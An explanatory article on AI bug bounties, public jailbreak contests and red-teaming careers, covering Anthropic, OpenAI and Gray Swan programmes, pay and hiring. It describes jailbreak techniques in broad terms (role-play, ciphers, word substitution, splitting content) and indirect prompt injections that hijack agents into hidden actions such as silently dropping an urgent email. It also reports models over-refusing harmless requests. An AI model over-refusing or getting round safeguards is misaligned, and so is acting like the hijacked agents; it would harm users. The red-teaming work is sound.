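# Bug bounties and public red-teaming challenges as a way into AI security careers

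## Which programmes pay outsiders to test AI models, and who can join?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), pay outsiders to defeat their models' safeguards against misuse. They offer contest prizes, rewards for reported flaws, and fees for confidential testing. Participants include professional security researchers and people with no background in the field, some of whom hope the work will lead to a job protecting AI systems against attack.

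Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it on behalf of the people responsible for it. AI companies use the term loosely, and when OpenAI (2023) recruited a network of outside testers, it acknowledged that "red teaming" had come to cover everything from exploring what a new model can do to automated attacks by other models. A bug bounty is narrower. It is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, usually through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that handles the submissions.

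A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. One well-known trick, which Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking contests, gives as an example, is to have the model play a character without restrictions. A trick like that may work on one question and fail on the next, so the private bounties look for a universal jailbreak: one method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. The company fixes the set beforehand. In the private test reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, testers had ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew a detailed answer to every one. (Constitutional classifiers are filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which Anthropic trains from a written list of allowed and disallowed content.)

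In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person typing to the model. Indirect prompt injection instead targets an AI agent, which is a model that can act, for example by browsing or running code. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read during a task, such as a web page or an email, to take over its behaviour, and the harm falls on the user who gave the agent the task.

### How a flaw in behaviour differs from a software flaw

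OpenAI excluded model-safety reports from its first bug bounty in 2023 because such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. An engineer can fix an ordinary software flaw by correcting particular lines of code, then check that the attack no longer works, but a jailbreak has no such lines to correct.

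In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier, which stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made fully robust.

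Companies and governments also lack an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System does for software flaws. They had none in June 2026, when the US government learned of the Amazon finding and put export controls on Fable 5 for eighteen days. Anthropic, which was not a neutral judge, held that the bypass was minor because weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could obtain the technique. Because existing tools improve, the score can fall while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software.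 The jailbreak would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it.

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so an attack that succeeded once may not succeed again. OpenAI (2026) rewards a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time.

### Four kinds of programme

These differences have shaped what companies pay for and whom they let in. In a private safety bounty, a company invites vetted people to break a specific safeguard. A public bounty accepts reports from anyone, mostly about security flaws and misbehaviour by AI agents. In an open contest, anyone can sign up to attempt tasks against models whose names are hidden, and the organiser ranks all entrants. An external red-teaming network is a pool of vetted outsiders whom a laboratory or contractor pays to do testing, usually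 in confidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI each run private and public bounties with similar names, so a beginner may mix them up and send a jailbreak to a programme that does not pay for jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. In August 2024 it set up a more ambitious one, described in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Testers got early access to an undeployed safeguard and could earn up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain such as cybersecurity or CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Entry was by invitation through HackerOne, and Anthropic sought applications from experienced AI security researchers and people who could demonstrate expertise in finding jailbreaks. It said it planned to open the programme more broadly later.

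Anthropic briefly opened its testing to the public in February 2025, with a challenge against a demonstration version of its classifiers that HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes. It then went back to invitations, explaining that they let its staff give testers timely feedback. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics, against an updated and still unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers from the previous year's programme took part from the start, and newcomers could apply. That round closed on 18 May, and on 22 May its participants moved to a successor programme on the new Claude Opus 4, which also admitted testers by application and invitation. The successor's scope could include other safety systems that Anthropic might develop, but Anthropic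 did not give a new reward figure for it.

The model-safety bounty still appears to be running. In July 2026 Anthropic listed a programme for vulnerabilities in its classifier systems among those it operates through HackerOne. The $25,000 figure comes from the round before the Opus 4 one, and newer models have long since replaced Opus 4, so the figure is only a rough guide to current rewards. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic also opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised to review submissions but mentioned no reward, so participants can report findings there but cannot yet expect payment.

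The security bounty is another matter altogether. Anthropic opened it to the public in May 2026, and Anthropic closed its older vulnerability disclosure programme and redirected reporters to the new one. Under the rules of 7 May, Anthropic pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (confident falsehoods) are out of scope, and anyone who finds one can send it to a separate mailbox, for which the rules promise no payment. The rest will be familiar to conventional bug hunters:

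- A report needs a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may dismiss theoretical reports that a scanner or an AI has produced.
- Only the first report of a flaw earns a reward, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn one bounty.
- The finder may tell nobody that the flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing, after which Anthropic will credit the finder by name if the finder agrees.

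### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has three programmes. The best-known rewards come from its security bounty, the programme furthest from jailbreaking. OpenAI launched the bounty in April 2023 with a maximum reward of $20,000 and raised that to $100,000 in March 2025, a change covered in ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. It raised the maximum again in November 2026 and mentioned the increase in a post about its security work. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the details.

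A reward can reach $172,000, but that figure is a little misleading because the maximum base reward is still $100,000, for an exceptional critical finding. The rest comes from bonuses, including a multiplier for well-made reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme. The larger change is in the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, whose midpoints more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now has a base reward of up to $30,000. For somebody who reports flaws regularly, these increases probably matter more than the $172,000 figure. Pogorelec notes that OpenAI also topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

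OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public in March 2026, covers harms that do not amount to a security vulnerability. OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data, other plausible and material harm by its agents, outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways around its account controls. The top reward is $7,500 for flaws in agentic products, according to Tom Quinn of the technology site DIGIT. Ordinary jailbreaks, such as getting ChatGPT to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would turn up, are out of scope.

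OpenAI runs private campaigns for the jailbreaks it does care about. The first, in July 2025, covered ChatGPT Agent, and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) sets out the terms of the next. Testers had to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting from a clean chat and without setting off OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to do this and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. Applicants gave their name and affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Those accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

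On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the series into an ongoing private programme, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applications are now rolling, and the form asks for name, affiliation and experience. Successful applicants still sign an NDA. GPT-5.6 became the only model in scope after 27 July. OpenAI said it would tell participants directly about later changes, so the public notice may be out of date.

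### Contests and networks

Gray Swan runs the main open contests. It held its first in September and October 2024, with 631 participants and $40,000 in prizes, and then opened the Arena, a standing platform for such events. Gray Swan (2025) reports that it had paid out more than $370,000 by June 2025. That month it added Proving Ground, a series of weekly practice challenges covering chat, images and agents, with a separate category for indirect prompt injection. Each successful break earns ten points on a public leaderboard. Gray Swan tells newcomers that some of its best testers started with no experience.

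The rules are lighter than an NDA. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* allows one registration per person, forbids attempts to identify the anonymised models, and requires participants to keep their jailbreaks private until 30 days after the event. Gray Swan's *Machine in the Middle* competition has much the same rules, but participants must also complete a survey beforehand to qualify for prizes.

Gray Swan also sells testing to laboratories. In *Test Safety at Scale*, the company offers challenges aimed at a specific model or type of risk, and says that laboratories use its platform to evaluate models before launch. Some of this work takes place in private arenas. The company also recruits testers through its open contests, and by June 2025 it had hired more than ten Arena participants as contractors.

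OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is the classic example of a vetted pool, but it has been closed to new applicants since 1 December 2023. OpenAI wanted experts in fields as varied as chemistry, law and child safety, and did not require technical skills or experience with AI. It chooses members for each project and pays them for their time, which could be as little as five hours a year. Members work under an NDA that may bind them indefinitely, although membership does not stop them from publishing their own research.

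Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) is a network that funds research groups rather than individual testers. Siva Kumar (2026) announced it on 27 July in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* as an extension of Microsoft's own AI Red Team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports that the funding goes to 18 university laboratories on six continents, without conditions. Pistorius (2026) reported a gift of $25,000 to a group at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) announced the same sum for its Alignment Research Group, but neither gift is a fee for testing Microsoft's models.

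### Which doors are open

The main terms in late 2026, or the latest that the companies had announced by then, were these:

| Programme | Scope | Top reward | Entry | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model-safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks of its classifiers | $25,000 (May 2025 round) | Application, then invitation | Not stated in the announcements |
| Anthropic cyber-jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None stated | Security researchers submit through HackerOne | Not stated in the announcements |
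| Anthropic security bounty | Infrastructure and code | No maximum in the rules | Public, apart from people under sanctions or in sanctioned countries | Silence until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biological risk | $50,000 | Rolling application, then selection | NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking and other abuse; no ordinary jailbreaks | $7,500 | Public | Not stated in the announcement |
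| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (Pogorelec) | Software vulnerabilities | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public | Responsible disclosure |
| Gray Swan open challenges | Jailbreaks, image attacks, prompt injection | Varies by contest; points in weekly practice | Anyone, one account each | Private until 30 days after the event |
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | Expert testing of models | Payment for time | Closed since 1 December 2023 | NDA |
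| Microsoft EXTRA (Infosecurity Magazine) | Independent university research | $25,000 gifts to the two groups named above | Microsoft selects university groups | No strings attached to the gifts |

A person with no track record can start with Gray Swan's open challenges, which require only registration. The public bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI don't require a track record either, but they pay only for flaws the company can reproduce. The two security bounties also require conventional software hacking skills, so someone who only knows how to manipulate chatbots will earn little from them.

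Applicants to Anthropic's model-safety bounty and OpenAI's Bio Bounty must show relevant experience. For the GPT-5 campaign, OpenAI invited people with experience in any of jailbreaking, security, or chemical and biological risk. A biosecurity specialist who has never jailbroken a model may therefore have a better chance of admission than a gifted amateur with no record of relevant work. The practical way into the Microsoft-funded part of EXTRA is to join one of the selected laboratories, which means getting a university place or a research post first.

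## What does the work involve, and what skills does it build?

Most of the work is trial and error. A tester writes a prompt, reads the reply, guesses why the attempt failed and tries something else, sometimes hundreds of times. Anthropic's two tests of its constitutional classifiers are good examples because the company published how it graded the testers and where the grading went wrong.

Anthropic's example of the rules behind the classifiers allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude generates many sample prompts and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic then translates some of them, rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains two filters on the result. The input filter checks what the user types. The output filter scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. An attacker therefore has to get past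 both filters and Claude's training to refuse, and a trick that gets past one may not work on the others.

### The private bounty

For the first test, in 2024, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Most had jailbroken models before, but some were newcomers. Anthropic counted 183 of the invitees as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the filters at least three times. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" of testing is the low end of an estimate with a midpoint of 4,720 hours. Anthropic based the estimate on usage logs and on testers' own reports of their hours, which may be too high.

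To grade the answers, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer the ten forbidden questions and listed the key points in its answers. A grading model then checked how many of those points appeared in each answer a tester obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

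Participants submitted 113 reports. None met the passing standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met the standard on more than five.

Even those partial successes make the attackers look more effective than they were, because most of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading and left the filters largely intact. Some testers reworded a question until its harmful purpose was gone, and others drew out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the listed points. Anthropic concluded that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which in this case was the grading. One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on an ordinary programming error that let a little more text through after the output filter had flagged an answer.

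The result also makes the defence look better than it should, because the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, and a filter that strict is bound to be hard to beat. Anthropic later built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a demonstration version. It had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told participants whether they had passed.

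Anthropic and HackerOne both report 339 participants, but Anthropic explains in a footnote that it counted only people who had passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, for an estimated 10,000 hours or more, so only about one in forty passed any. Those 339 people spent around 3,700 hours on it in total, an average of about eleven hours and nearly 900 chats each, although individual totals probably varied widely.

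Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entries did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged only one of them universal, by the two-person team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's entry borderline because he had to feed in parts of the answer to the last question and rework the method for some of the others. Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana each used different jailbreaks for different questions. The most successful methods fell into four broad groups: ciphers and encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for harmful words, and prompt injection.

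The grader was again a model, Claude, which compared each answer with one from an unguarded model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different result if graded again. Most participants who hit this problem ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the two people who had stopped one level short, so the errors probably didn't stop anyone from winning.

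The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker has no grader and can only test the instructions by following them, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and patch the weakness. Quick feedback and a fixed target help people learn the work, but a tester on a live system can't count on either.

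### From chatbots to agents

Gray Swan's contests show how the work has changed as companies have moved from chatbots to agents.

| Contest | Target | Participants | Models | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | Chatbots | 631 | 25 | 100,000 | 10,000 jailbreaks submitted |
| March–April 2025 | Agents, attacked directly or indirectly | Almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | About 62,000 successes |
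| Late 2025 | Agents, attacked indirectly | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 successes |

In the first contest, the Jailbreaking Championship (Gray Swan, 2024), participants tried to get a chatbot to produce harmful text with a single message. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, recalls that participants often jailbroke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes, and usually jailbroke models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

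The second contest, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, gave the models simulated tools and rules to follow. In one scenario, an assistant could look up medical records, and the participant had to make it disclose another patient's records. Gray Swan released 44 such target behaviours in four waves. They covered leaks of confidential information, harmful goals, forbidden content and forbidden actions. An AI judge gave the first verdict, and the institute's staff heard appeals.

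Participants broke every model on every behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) reports success rates from 1.47% of attempts against the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. More usefully, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that indirect prompt injections succeeded more often than direct attacks, with rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. These can't be shares of all attempts, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%, so the gap between the two rates matters more than their size.

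Gray Swan's next big contest was harder and focused entirely on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 scenarios, in which agents used online tools, wrote code or operated a computer through screenshots. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, keep any sign of this out of the agent's final message to the user. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a model scored how well the final message hid it.

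Every model failed on some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and Gray Swan had asked companies to switch off their additional filters. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work, so the contest didn't test attackers who adapt over a longer exchange.

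The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the competition data because models grow robust to a fixed set of known attacks, whereas human contestants keep finding new ones, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Gray Swan has therefore made the contest a regular event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between the start of 2026 and August.

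On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, against production agent harnesses (the software that turns a model into a working agent). Fredrikson told Kahn that configuring the test environments and setting up attacks now takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson still thinks a non-technical undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises the new platform as more accessible to people of all backgrounds. Gray Swan needs recruits, so its encouragement calls for some caution. Its admission that the work has become more technical is more credible because it might discourage them.

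### The skills that testers practise

The central skill is forming a hypothesis about a defence and testing it. Anthropic told its private testers how the system was built, so when an attempt was blocked, they could investigate whether the input filter, the output filter or the model itself had stopped it. The obvious way to find out is to change one thing at a time.

Understanding a general weakness is far more useful to a tester than collecting tricks. Dziemian and colleagues found that one participant had produced a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When they reran successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Testers therefore probably learn more by practising on a hard target, though more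 slowly.

The work also takes persistence. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts for each success. In the spring 2025 contest, the top five finishers apparently broke nearly everything there was to break. Each had exactly 924 breaks, which is the total that 44 behaviours on 21 models would give, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed.

Many testers get the reporting wrong. In its private bounty, Anthropic required message identifiers so it could check the original exchange, and asked for a plain version of any disguised output. It left 28 of the 113 reports out of its analysis. Seventeen were not applicable, nine attacked the wrong subject area, and resubmissions had replaced the other two. Contests can have looser requirements. Dziemian and colleagues judged each attack on a single run, and many of the attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model.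 A contest winner may therefore have had little practice at producing attacks that work reliably, as OpenAI's public safety bounty requires.

In 2025, Gray Swan also rewarded participants for finding harmless requests that a model refused. The rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* required each of a participant's examples to differ meaningfully from the others, so participants had to recognise when two findings were essentially the same.

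There is less evidence on scripting and setting up agent environments. Some of Anthropic's testers used other models to help develop attacks, and they had API access to the system, so they could automate their attempts. Laboratories also automate the search for attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. But in the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan supplied the environments through a web page, so participants could do well without building anything. Gray Swan has published the contest's evaluation kit without most of the attacks, and anyone who wants practice can use it to try their own attacks on any model.

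### How skill is spread

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with eleven tasks that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. About 98% of active players solved the first task and 34% solved the last, which required chaining several steps to get private performance reviews out of an AI assistant.

The 98% figure covers only active players, defined as those who solved at least one task, so nearly all of them were bound to have solved the easiest one. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last, though many of the others may never have tried.

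Figures from Bozdemir and colleagues suggest that most people who got started did rather well, although the researchers describe a divide between an elite and a long tail. The median active player solved ten of the eleven tasks, and typically solved a first one about 20 minutes after launching it. The last task was the main barrier. Of the 124 players who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved it, compared with one of the other 93. Simple bypasses are evidently common knowledge, so a beginner who manages a few of them has not yet shown much skill. The strongest players stand out by completing attacks that need several steps in the right order.

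None of this shows how much players learn from the contests. A player who solved everything in ten days may already have had the skill. The survey before Gray Swan's *Machine in the Middle* contest was meant to help measure this "skill uplift".

### What contests leave out

Contestants don't design the measurement, because the organiser chooses the forbidden questions, decides what counts as success and builds the grader. These tasks are difficult. Anthropic's first grader gave credit for answers that would have been of little use to a criminal. In the late 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues set the pass mark for concealment at seven out of ten based on earlier contests, without testing that choice on the new data. Contestants also get little practice at judging harm, because when an automatic grader scores an answer about chemistry, they don't need to know whether the chemistry is right.

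Red-teamers also don't build the fix. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one response to attackers who had learned to split harmful content between a prompt and an answer that each looked innocent. The original filters checked the two separately, so Anthropic replaced them with a single filter that checks both together. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but increased computation by 50%. Its researchers then added a lighter first check, which examines the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger filter. The finished system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. In 1,700 hours of further red teaming, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The attackers had exposed the weakness, but balancing security against computation and needless refusals was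 a separate job. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne also says that finding flaws takes a different mindset from building and reinforcing models.

Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help fix the weaknesses they exploit. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be the same attack repeated many times. Someone has to work out which attacks are distinct before a laboratory can learn much from them, but a leaderboard that counts successful breaks gives contestants little reason to do so.

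## Do results in these programmes lead to paid work?

Prize money alone is a poor living for nearly everyone who enters. The clearest figures come from the public challenge of February 2025, because Anthropic published both the prize money and the time spent. The prizes totalled $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of attempts, or a little under $15 an hour. However, those hours cover only the people who passed at least one question. All entrants together spent 10,000 hours or more, which lowers the average to $5.50 an hour or less.

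Almost no one earned close to the average. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue won the $10,000, and the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won the $20,000. Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana also cleared every level. They were owed nothing under the announced terms, but Anthropic gave them the remaining $25,000 to share. More than 330 other people who had passed a question received no money. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so the earliest entrants had started without any promise of payment.

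When a handful of people win all the prize money, the average is a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect. The median participant earned nothing, and anyone deciding whether to enter should plan on the same unless they have good reason to think they are among the best few in the field. The 2024 private bounty was even harder, since nobody qualified for the full $15,000.

Gray Swan paid out $171,800 in its month-long contest in spring 2025, an average of about $86 for each of the nearly 2,000 participants. That works out to less than ten cents per attempt and about $2.77 per successful break, which is a very good price for the labs that use the data.

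Speed can matter as much as skill. In *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, Ayla Croft describes the start of Gray Swan's 2024 championship, when competitors raced to win the prize for each "first break". She competed from Puerto Rico through power cuts and finished 31st with 1,900 points, against about 2,300 for the leaders. She mentions no winnings.

The best-documented case is Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* reports that he made $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, which is less than $10 per challenge. He was a stronger entrant than most, tying for the most breaks in the spring 2025 contest and coming fourth on speed. His total hours aren't public, but he told Gray Swan that he once spent several hours on one model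 in one challenge. One employer has advertised similar work at $50 to $80 an hour, which would pay $10,000 for 125 to 200 hours.

Prizes have since grown. The contest that opened the relaunched Arena in October 2026 offered $300,000, which Kahn reports came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's comparable contest in late 2025 drew 464 participants. A similar turnout would bring the average to roughly $650 per participant, much more than $86, but the tasks are also harder and the money may be just as concentrated. For most people, the financial case for entering therefore depends on whether it leads to a job.

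### Who got hired

Gray Swan has made the strongest claims. In June 2025 it reported that, besides its ten or more contractors, it had hired several people full-time from the Arena and brought interns into its research teams. It has given different counts elsewhere, writing in its report on the spring contest that it had "hired and contracted" more than fourteen Arena winners, and in its announcement of the weekly challenges that it had "connected dozens of participants to contracts and jobs".

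These figures could all be true, because "connected" may include jobs at other companies or introductions that came to nothing. The smaller numbers are safer to rely on because they describe people Gray Swan itself took on.

Gray Swan also benefits from making such claims because they attract recruits, and it subtitled its June 2025 announcement "The Fastest Path to AI Red Teaming Careers". It has not published how many participants were looking for work, so outsiders can't check the claims. Fourteen people would be 0.7% of the spring contest's entrants, but that isn't a success rate, because some of the fourteen may have come from other contests and many entrants probably never wanted a job. Dividing by the 15,000 Arena users wouldn't give a success rate either. Forbes describes them as security professionals, but according to Kahn the number measures participation in a Discord chat channel.

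Gray Swan has about 50 employees, so even if it filled every vacancy from its own leaderboard, it could hire only a small fraction of the people on it.

The relaunched Arena adds training certificates, along with beginner challenges between the big competitions. The certificates are something of a change of approach, since in June 2025 Gray Swan stressed that its weekly challenges were not "a course or a certification". The company may also invite top performers to join a group that works on real testing engagements. That invitation is probably worth more than a certificate. The certificates were less than seven weeks old in early December 2026, so employers have had little time to find out whether the people who hold them are any good.

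Bettridge is the clearest example of a contest result leading to paid work. After the spring contest he became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan, while keeping his application security job at Blizzard. But he was already a working security engineer before he became known for breaking models. His case is therefore good evidence that the Arena can help someone move between branches of security, but weak evidence that it can bring a complete outsider into the profession.

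Croft may be a more encouraging example for people who don't win. She finished 31st in 2024, and her name is on the byline of Gray Swan's report about the spring 2025 contest, so she was apparently writing for the organiser by then. If so, her middling rank did not stop her, and her public account of the championship may have helped her more than her score did. It is unclear whether the work was a paid job or how she got it. The report also profiles Wyatt Walls, who specialises in indirect prompt injection and explains his methods in public threads on X, but it mentions no job that followed.

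The later careers of the five people who won Anthropic's challenge are harder to trace, but that doesn't mean the challenge failed to help them, because people seldom announce what got them hired. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked the winners by name and invited applications from research engineers and scientists who wanted to work on jailbreak robustness, but it did not offer the winners an interview.

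The available examples are biased in the other direction, towards success. Companies write profiles of people they hired. Someone who entered ten contests, applied for six jobs and heard nothing back has little reason to write about it, and no organiser will do it for them. A few success stories therefore show that this route can lead to a job, but not how often it does.

### What employers ask for

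Job advertisements are better evidence than success stories, because an employer that misdescribes what it wants will waste time on the wrong applicants. Trajectory Labs, a start-up that tests AI products for leading laboratories, has published two relevant advertisements, *AI Red Teamer (Contract)* and *AI Red Teamer*. These can be compared with Gray Swan's *Red Team Engineer* and two from OpenAI, *Red Team Specialist* for cybersecurity and *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*.

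| Post | Pay | Main requirements | Weight given to jailbreaks and contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, contract (late 2025) | $50–80 an hour | Proven ability to break or secure AI systems | Jailbreaks and significant bounty findings "highly valued" |
| Trajectory Labs, rolling applications | "Competitive" | Successful jailbreaks, Python, command line | Jailbreaks essential; contest entry "highly valued" |
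| Gray Swan, Red Team Engineer | $110,000–185,000 a year, plus bonus and equity | At least a year in AI red teaming or related research; clear reports | Arena experience "a plus" |
| OpenAI, cyber | $198,000–320,000 a year, plus equity | Depth in cybersecurity or model evaluation; code; clear communication | Contests not mentioned |
| OpenAI, biosafety | $158,400–320,000 a year, plus equity | At least eight years' technical experience with CBRN risks | Model red teaming "nice to have" |

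In these five advertisements from three companies, contest results count most for the lowest-paid jobs. The sample is small, but the duties fairly clearly explain the pattern.

Trajectory Labs mainly needs people who can break models, so it has applicants jailbreak a leading model in a game and then interviews them for half an hour with the founders. A contest record may help someone get noticed, but a person without one can still pass the test. The work is remote and open to applicants anywhere in the world, whereas OpenAI's cyber post is in San Francisco or Seattle and its biosafety post allows remote work only within the United States. For somebody whose one proven skill is jailbreaking, Trajectory Labs is the most accessible of the three employers. The contract rate looks good compared with prize money, though a contract to test one unreleased product may not last long.

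Even Gray Swan, which runs the Arena, treats Arena experience only as a plus. Its red-team engineers design new challenges, verify other people's breaks, build tools to detect cheating and write reports for clients. Contestants practise little of this. Gray Swan also looks for a background in conventional security research or penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission. But it encourages people who don't meet every requirement to apply, and says it cares more about ability than credentials, so a strong Arena competitor without a degree could reasonably apply.

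For the cyber post, OpenAI wants someone who can distinguish behaviour that only breaches policy from behaviour that gives attackers real help. This includes judging whether an attack is reliable and feasible, and whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Candidates can have deep expertise in either security or model evaluation, provided they know enough about the other field to work in both. They must also be able to write code that automates tests. The person hired will spend some time on OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, particularly on reports that need cyber expertise. Submitting careful reports to that bounty would therefore be relevant experience for an applicant, but it would not replace deep expertise in either field.

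For its biosafety specialist job, OpenAI is looking for a senior scientist who can learn red teaming. The specialist will run the Bio Bounty, which includes reviewing applications, inviting known experts and making the final judgement of biological risk before OpenAI pays an award. A biologist with ten years in the laboratory could use the Bio Bounty to gain the red-teaming experience they lack and become known to the people who run it. A talented jailbreaker with no biology experience can't make up for the missing eight years of technical work by winning contests.

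### What makes a result count

A result is a hiring signal only if an employer can check it and weaker candidates could not easily have produced it. Employers can check most contest results. Gray Swan, for example, gives participants shareable profiles with verified performance figures, which are stronger evidence than a CV line that says "experienced in jailbreaking".

Telling strong candidates from weak ones is harder. The top five in the spring 2025 contest differed only in speed, and Croft finished 31st the year before with more than four-fifths of the leaders' points. In weekly practice, a high total may reflect free time as much as talent. A rank is most informative when the applicant also states how many people entered, which targets the applicant broke and how many others broke them.

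Employers also have to judge how much of the work was the applicant's own. Bettridge had Claude write one of his prompts, which ran to 4,225 words. That was a sensible use of the tool, and Trajectory Labs values skill with AI coding agents, but a leaderboard doesn't show whether someone directed such tools well or just let them run. The new Arena requires a human to drive each agent, and Kahn reports that Gray Swan bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaves. Employers can check what an applicant contributes more directly with a live test like the one at Trajectory Labs.

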